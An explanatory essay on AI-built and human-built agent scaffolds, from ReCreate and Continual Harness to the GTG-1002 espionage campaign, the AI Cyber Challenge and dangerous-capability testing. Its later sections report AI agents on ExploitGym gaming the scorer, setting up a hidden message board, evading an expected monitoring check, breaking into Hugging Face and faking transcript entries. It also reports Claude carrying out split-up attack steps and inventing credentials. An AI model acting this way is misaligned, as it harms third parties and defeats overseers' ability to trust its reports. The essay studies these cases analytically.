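Hao and colleagues argue for automation by comparing five human-designed scaffolds for fixing software bugs. All five used GPT-4o on the same 300 issues. Between them, they solved 184 issues. The best one solved 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. The researchers conclude that the best scaffold missed 37 issues the model could have solved.

That probably overstates the effect of design, because the study didn't include five runs of any one scaffold for comparison. A scaffold with a one in five chance of fixing a particular bug has about a two in three chance of fixing it at least once in five runs. Some of the 37 issues may therefore reflect luck.

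In ReCreate, Claude Opus 4.5 designs the scaffold and GPT-5 mini does the tasks. Opus reads GPT-5 mini's attempts at about 20 practice tasks, suggests a change after each one, and then merges the suggestions, leaving out those that fit only a single task. Across 13 sets of test tasks, the finished scaffolds averaged 66.2, compared with 60.1 for the best human-designed method. The human-designed methods were general prompting techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, so the comparison did not include pipelines that experts had built for each field.

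When GPT-5 mini also designed the scaffolds, they failed to beat the human-designed methods in most fields. The good scaffolds depended on Opus, so a critic who wants to know what GPT-5 mini can do may raise the same objection as before, with Opus in place of the human designers.

The reply is stronger when the same model designs the scaffold and works within it. Hao and colleagues also tested this setup. With Opus in both roles, ReCreate beat the human-designed baseline in every field they tried.

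### What people supplied to ReCreate

Even when an AI designs the scaffold, people supply a starting agent, a set of permitted changes, a scoring method and some practice tasks. ReCreate's work on Django, a large web-programming project, shows which of these contained knowledge of the task.

- The starting scaffold contained a good deal. Hao and colleagues call it minimal, but it tells the model to locate the relevant files, analyse the code, implement a change, verify it and submit. The finished scaffold has seven steps: those five in the same order, with a new step for understanding the issue and another for a final check.
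- The permitted changes contained very little. Opus could edit the agent's role, procedure, tools and memory, which nearly any agent has.
- The scoring program ran tests that establish whether a repair works. These tests define correct behaviour for each bug, and Opus could read the results for the practice tasks.
- All the practice tasks came from Django, and so did the 211 test issues. Opus could learn habits that suit this one project.

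One of the paper's examples shows how easily a human contribution can look like a discovery. Agents often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the grader with an empty file. Hao and colleagues suggest that a designer could learn from such failures to add a command that displays the changes before submission, but their published starting scaffold already includes that command.

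The starting scaffolds did very poorly on their own in most fields, so Opus must have added something useful. The evidence from Django is thin, because ReCreate fixed 127 of the 211 issues and the best human-designed method fixed 124. The average over all 13 sets is much stronger evidence, since it covers 1,681 tasks and the gain is far too large to be chance.

Models can evidently tailor a scaffold to a benchmark just as people can. One of the memories Opus saved advises the agent to run the tests listed in a file called expected_tests.txt, and uses the benchmark's own name for tests that a correct repair should make pass. This advice would not help a programmer with an ordinary bug report. The same scaffold forbids the agent to look at test files.

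### An evolved harness for command-line tasks

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a simpler harness, which had only a short prompt and one tool for running shell commands. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analysed the failures and edited the harness, so no stronger model was helping a weaker one, although GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting when editing.

In each round, the model uses the harness to attempt each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. One copy of the model writes reports on why attempts succeeded or failed. Another edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The next round tests those predictions, and the system reverses edits that did not work. After ten rounds, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, above the 71.9% that OpenAI's Codex harness scored with the same model.

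The predictions help to show whether GPT-5.4 understood the failures or just made changes until something worked. About 34% of the fixes it predicted came true, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. It was much worse at predicting harm, as only 12% of the failures it predicted occurred, compared with about 6% by chance. GPT-5.4 therefore had some insight into what was wrong, but it relied on the scoring program to catch edits that broke other tasks.

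Lin and colleagues then added the evolved parts to the starting harness one at a time. Each task had two attempts, so each percentage corresponds to a number of successes out of 178.

| Added to the starting harness | Change in percentage points | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | +5.6 | +10 |
| Tools | +3.3 | +6 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +4 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | −4 |
| Everything | +7.3 | +13 |

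Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools. Here it makes the agent do one more check, modelled on the benchmark's scoring, before finishing. The first three gains add up to more than the full harness's gain, partly because memory, middleware and the prompt all lead the agent to check its work, and repeated checks waste time.

Lin and colleagues infer that factual structure carries over to new tasks and models, whereas strategy written as prose does not. The table supports this only weakly. A loss of four successes could easily be due to chance, and the memory, which helped most, is itself a list of 12 written lessons.

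There is also a problem with the headline gain, because GPT-5.4 edited the harness using the same 89 tasks that produced the final score, and the system kept the version with the best score out of ten. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were not used in the editing, the finished harness solved 378 of 500 tasks, compared with 376 for the starting harness, and used 12% fewer tokens.

Three models from other companies gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points from the finished harness. This is good evidence that the edits did not merely suit the way GPT-5.4 works. But those models were tested on the same 89 tasks, so their gains don't show that the harness would help with other tasks.

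Human expertise also entered the system in the first round, when a separate agent read public material about coding agents and used it to write a few starting skills. Later rounds could discard those skills, but the system could borrow more from human designers than its near-empty starting harness suggests.

### Harnesses that a model writes while it plays

Ten rounds of two attempts at 89 tasks make 1,780 scored trials. With that much feedback, a search can succeed without much insight. If one random edit in 50 improves a harness and the scoring program always detects an improvement, a search through 200 random edits should find about four good ones. A model that writes a harness for a task it hasn't seen before has to work out what is going wrong from a few attempts, which is much closer to general agency.

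Joel Zhang, who built the Gemini harness for Pokémon Blue by hand, later let Gemini try designing its own. For Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of the game, he removed the ready-made agents for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles, and gave Gemini general tools for writing code and defining its own agents. Gemini finished that game and then Pokémon Crystal, where it wrote out a truth table in its notes to solve a switch puzzle.

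Gemini's engineering was sometimes poor. It once deleted a working menu tool, wrote a replacement for choosing where to fly, and saved a note to trust the new tool. It then called the tool in the wrong format and stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this way of working into a fixed procedure. At regular intervals, a second call to the same model, the Refiner, reads the recent play. It looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or making no progress towards an objective, and rewrites the prompt, agents, skills and memories. The game then continues from the same point, so the model cannot retry a section with different harnesses until one happens to work.

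The researchers compared Continual Harness on Pokémon Red and Emerald with a minimal harness and an expert one, which drew on the PokeAgent organisers' harness and Zhang's own. Continual Harness started from the minimal harness and closed more than half of the gap in button presses between the two. Most of the remaining gap came from dialogue-heavy gyms and long battles.

With the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-written harness mainly saved money. The model reached all 31 milestones up to the third badge in Emerald at a median cost of $130. In the minimal harness, without the additions, it reached 98% of them for $215. Flash, a smaller model, reached 80% for $42 in the best self-refining version and 77% for $30 in the minimal harness, with large differences between runs.

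Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models, reached 20% of the milestones in the minimal harness and fewer in every self-refining version. All three models used the same human-written Refiner procedure, but it helped one and hurt another. The quality of the resulting harness must therefore have depended heavily on the model, which is evidence for the reply.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own navigation code, the kind of tool that Hershey had built by hand for Claude. Navigation is one skill that can be measured directly. At first, the code's routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%.

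*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* describes a similar method, called AutoEvolve, in which the model builds its own harness. These harnesses kept pace with an expert one for most of the benchmark. Starting with a harness from an earlier run sped up early progress by as much as 20%. When the researcher froze such a harness, it did worse in the harder parts, which suggests that the model had written it for the situations the model had met so far. The two projects share some authors and use the same game, so neither independently confirms the other.

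Karten, Zhang and colleagues say that their system started with no domain scaffolding, but even the minimal harness includes a text map from the game's memory. This map is like the one in Zhang's first Gemini harness, although it covers little more than the screen. Every harness in this comparison had the map, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

The Refiner also contains lessons that people learned from Pokémon. Its builders had watched Gemini play for thousands of hours and designed the Refiner to look for the failures they had seen. They told it how to recognize when Gemini was lost, without giving it the route through a cave.

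### Continual Harness on unfamiliar games

Models know Pokémon from walkthroughs, so the games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of how a model handles an unfamiliar game. Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026) ran Continual Harness once on each of the 25 public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 20.54% at a cost of $774. The same model scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674 in Hermes, a production harness that Barbaste and colleagues describe as having a self-improving skill loop.

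Hermes finished more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves heavily. On the levels each finished, Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline and Hermes used 15.3 times as many. Part of that difference arose because Continual Harness had to stop at five times the human count on any level, while Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions, which also raised its cost.

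Gemini wrote the skills in both harnesses, but whether it kept and reused them depended a lot on the people who designed the harness. In Continual Harness, they had made saving and running skills two of the six basic things the model could do, and 62% of its actions came from skills it had saved. In Hermes, Gemini kept writing similar route-finding and grid-reading programs from scratch, and only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls saved a skill or memory.

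People also improved this self-improving harness for the benchmark. They kept more of the model's reasoning between moves, made the Refiner run after every completed level or lost game, and added a confidence rating to each memory. These changes contain no game rules, so the objection applies to them only weakly. However, the builders had access to the public games and report no score on hidden ones.

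### How far back does the human contribution go?

A critic can raise the regress objection to each of these results by pointing to an earlier human choice. Even if Gemini wrote the skills, people wrote the Refiner. If a model wrote the Refiner, people still chose the benchmark, and a model that chose the benchmark had still learned from human writing.

*Co-Evolving Model Weights, Harness, and Task Solutions* (2026) argues more narrowly, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, that the evaluator and the harness around the task still limit how much self-modifying agents can improve. That is plausible, since the search doesn't select for improvements that the evaluator fails to reward. But limiting a search is different from supplying its result. For example, a script that rejects timetables with clashes contains no method for finding a timetable without them.

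The regress needs a stopping point, because otherwise Rutherford's teachers would get the credit for his model of the atom. Defenders of AI systems need one too, or they could credit a model with designing a scaffold that it had copied from a programmer's website.

Chollet's measure counts only help that shortened the solution to the task at hand, which gives the critic a principled place to stop tracing help back. It treats scored trials as experience, so a harness that took 1,780 trials to develop earns less credit than an identical one that a model wrote when it first saw the task.

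A defender can trace credit back only as far as the last human decision that depended on the particular problem. By this rule, Huang and Yang's hint to use induction counts as a human contribution, because they had read the problem when they wrote it. AlphaZero's tree search doesn't count as one for any given chess position, because nobody chose it with that position in mind. The skills that Gemini wrote for an ARC-AGI-3 game are Gemini's, even though people built the system that prompted it to write them.

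The two rules give different results for Lin and colleagues' harness. GPT-5.4 wrote the edits, and no person told it how to solve any of the 89 tasks, so the defender can fairly call it the author. Under Chollet's rule, it loses most of the credit because it had practised on those tasks. Authorship is a reasonable question, but the harness's results on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved two more tasks out of 500, are a better guide to whether it can be trusted with new work.

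## Can a human-built pipeline be dangerous without a general agent?

The human share of a result matters much less to the damage a system can do than to what the result shows about the model. If a pipeline steals a hospital's records, the hospital loses the same records whether a model worked out the attack or people wrote it into the scaffold. The attacker doesn't need to know how much the model contributed, just as the college that needed only a timetable didn't.

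Discounting the parts of the result that came from human design still matters when estimating how much danger the model added. If experts supplied every hard step of an attack, a script could perhaps have done the rest, and denying them the model would have prevented little. But a model that contributes no ideas may still do the routine work on far more targets than the experts could handle themselves.

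### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case that AI could become extremely capable without a general agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of very advanced AI usually picture it as the mind of a single rational agent. He proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop that January, set out the argument in short steps:

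1. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or in other words provide services.
2. Research and development is itself a set of tasks that AI can automate.
3. Automating it makes the technology improve faster, including the tools for further research.
4. The result is a range of services wide enough to cover the tasks people do.

Drexler considers the automated development of new services to be general intelligence. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his view that agents are "a class of service-providing products" and not a necessary engine of progress. In this view, people could have a service that finds flaws in software without building an agent that has finding them as its goal. The service could still be dangerous, since it would find flaws for an attacker as readily as for the software's owner.

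Drexler claims that capable services are possible without a general agent. The usual reply is that competition favours more autonomous systems. Someone who wants to make money would rather give the whole aim to one system than choose and combine services, and every decision left to a person slows the work down. This reply is compatible with Drexler's claim, but it implies that people will build general agents anyway.

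### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair flaws in software. In the final, seven teams' systems worked on real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

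These are combined totals for all seven systems. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found, though one sentence of DARPA's announcement still gives 68% as the share of flaws found.

People designed the systems, but in quite different ways. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and results, describes how the company Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed subtasks and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed that a good decomposition made them unnecessary. Another company, Theori, let its models direct as much of the work as possible.

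Trail of Bits finished second with 219.4 points and Theori third with 210.7. Theori would have finished ahead without a 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. The result does not support the view that the more autonomous design must win, but it is a weak test because both systems stopped working partway through the final. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and built most of its lead after close rivals had stopped.

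Zhang and colleagues also tried basic methods on the planted flaws, under easier conditions than the contest's. One was fuzzing, in which a conventional program feeds altered inputs to the software until something goes wrong. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. The researchers conclude that a system that applied basic methods reliably in the real contest would have ranked among the top three.

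A fuzzer has no goals and makes no plans, yet it finds weaknesses that an attacker could use, so a potentially harmful capability does not require a general agent. The contest rewarded defence, but attackers also have to find flaws, although that is only one part of an attack. The engineered systems also went beyond fuzzing, which had missed at least 20 of the 54 flaws they found.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

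Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a pipeline that people built to do harm. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group had built a framework that connected Claude to mostly standard, open-source security tools. Anthropic divides the work as follows.

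| Stage | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | Chose the targets | Very little |
| Looking for weaknesses | Gave general direction | Mapped the networks and looked for flaws |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Prepared and carried out the attack |
| Moving through the network | Approved the use of stolen passwords | Tested which systems they opened |
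| Taking data | Decided what to take | Searched and sorted the data |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes. These figures, like a count of interventions, leave out the earlier work of building the framework and don't measure how much each decision mattered.

Accounts also differ on who divided the attacks into steps. Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude to break them into tasks for other copies of Claude. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, says that the operators did this. The smuggled-intelligence objection would depend on who did it, and the published evidence doesn't settle that.

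Splitting the attack into steps also made each task look legitimate by itself, whoever did the splitting. The operators told Claude that it was taking part in defensive security testing. A model trained to refuse an attack may still carry out its parts if its context doesn't show that they belong to one. Splitting up a task can therefore make a system more dangerous even when it makes no step easier.

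Outsiders have questioned both the evidence and the 80% to 90% estimate. The Stack reports complaints from security specialists that Anthropic published almost no details they could verify, such as the technical traces defenders use to search their own networks. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one researcher who called the announcement a marketing stunt. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said it looked like a hybrid operation under human direction. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

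Anthropic's own findings partly support Mitrokotsa. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. If she is right about scripts, Claude added little to the danger, and restricting access to it would not have helped much. The damage to the organisations the group broke into would be the same either way. According to Live Science, most experts agree that the significance of the case does not depend on whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work.

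The campaign also shows why operators have an incentive to give a model more autonomy. The same staff could have attacked more targets without stopping to approve each stage. Claude's mistakes gave them a reason to keep approving each stage, but that reason weakens as models become more reliable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their underlying abilities, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

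METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research.

1. Some agents had received tasks that were impossible, through an unintended fault in the benchmark. They began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer.
2. They noticed one another's activity in a shared service for installing software, and turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.
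3. They divided up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.
4. Hoping to learn how the scorer worked, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack on the company as outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. They were also trying to get around a check they believed was in place, in which the scorer would read their records to see how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

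OpenAI contributed to the incident by choosing a hacking test, lowering the safeguards and launching tens of thousands of agents, some with impossible tasks. But none of these decisions included a plan to attack Hugging Face. In its report, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The objection about human design barely applies here, because the agents chose the target and organised the work themselves.

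METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. They also inferred some of the motives of the agents in the incident from those agents' written reasoning. METR says the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so the incident is stronger evidence about many agents working together than about one.

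### Builders' limits and agents' choices

What a pipeline can do depends on the skill of its builders, who also choose its target. It can malfunction, but a malfunction seldom leads it to pursue a new plan. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one system produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. A general agent can respond to an obstacle in a way its builders did not choose. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised installation service offline and rebuilt it, but within days the agents had found another way to leave messages there.

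The two risks need different defences. A harmful pipeline has people behind it who can be found and stopped. Anthropic, for example, banned GTG-1002's accounts. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user to ban. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI plans to restrict internet access, isolate its test environments better and monitor the models' reasoning more closely.

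The need for skilled builders limits the danger less than it may seem to, because other people can copy a finished pipeline. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. This helps defenders, but it also lets anyone else run the code without the expertise that went into it. Models can also supply some of that expertise. Zhang and colleagues report that AI wrote over 90% of the code for the system that finished fourth.

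A pipeline can also cause harm that its builders did not intend if it contains an agent that directs its own work. GTG-1002's framework gave Claude considerable freedom between approvals. If a malicious group used more capable agents, they might do the harm the group planned and unplanned harm as well.

### Scaffolds in safety tests

Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities has to choose a scaffold, and the right choice depends on whose use the test is meant to predict. Testing the model alone or in a simple general-purpose harness can understate what a skilled group could build. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, an input that triggered each of the 63 planted flaws, and it repaired 33. The finalists' systems repaired 43 without that help, including at least ten that Claude Code had failed to fix. The seven teams, with several models each, had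 more chances than one harness, but a determined group can also try many designs and pick a scaffold that suits its model.

A heavily engineered test can overstate what a novice could do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

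The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with language models got further on average, and the researchers' combined estimate is that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable.

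In this trial, the novices had to do the work of a scaffold. They decided what to ask, judged whether the answers were right and carried out the steps. On one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that beginners would find hard to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The participants and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the gap could have more than one cause. It is still a good reason not to treat correct answers in computer tests as a measure of what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

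Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the worst case or the effect of adding scaffolding, such as easier interfaces or automated laboratory equipment. A skilled group could build such scaffolding and share it with novices. A trial of novices using an ordinary chat window would then no longer represent what novices can do.

Developers' policies have mostly focused on the skilled attacker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests that use the best available scaffolds to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 lists scaffolding, further training and expert prompting among the resources a realistic attacker might have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes testing software called Inspect, which includes a simple general-purpose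 agent that testers can replace with their own scaffold.

A test with capable agents and reduced safeguards can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and it can also give false scores. Within hours of setting up their message board, the ExploitGym agents worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks without exploiting the intended flaw, and METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. Someone who looked only at the scores could have credited the models with successful attacks that never happened. Reading the agents' transcripts is a better but incomplete check. Agents had faked some of the entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though METR saw only small trials of the technique.
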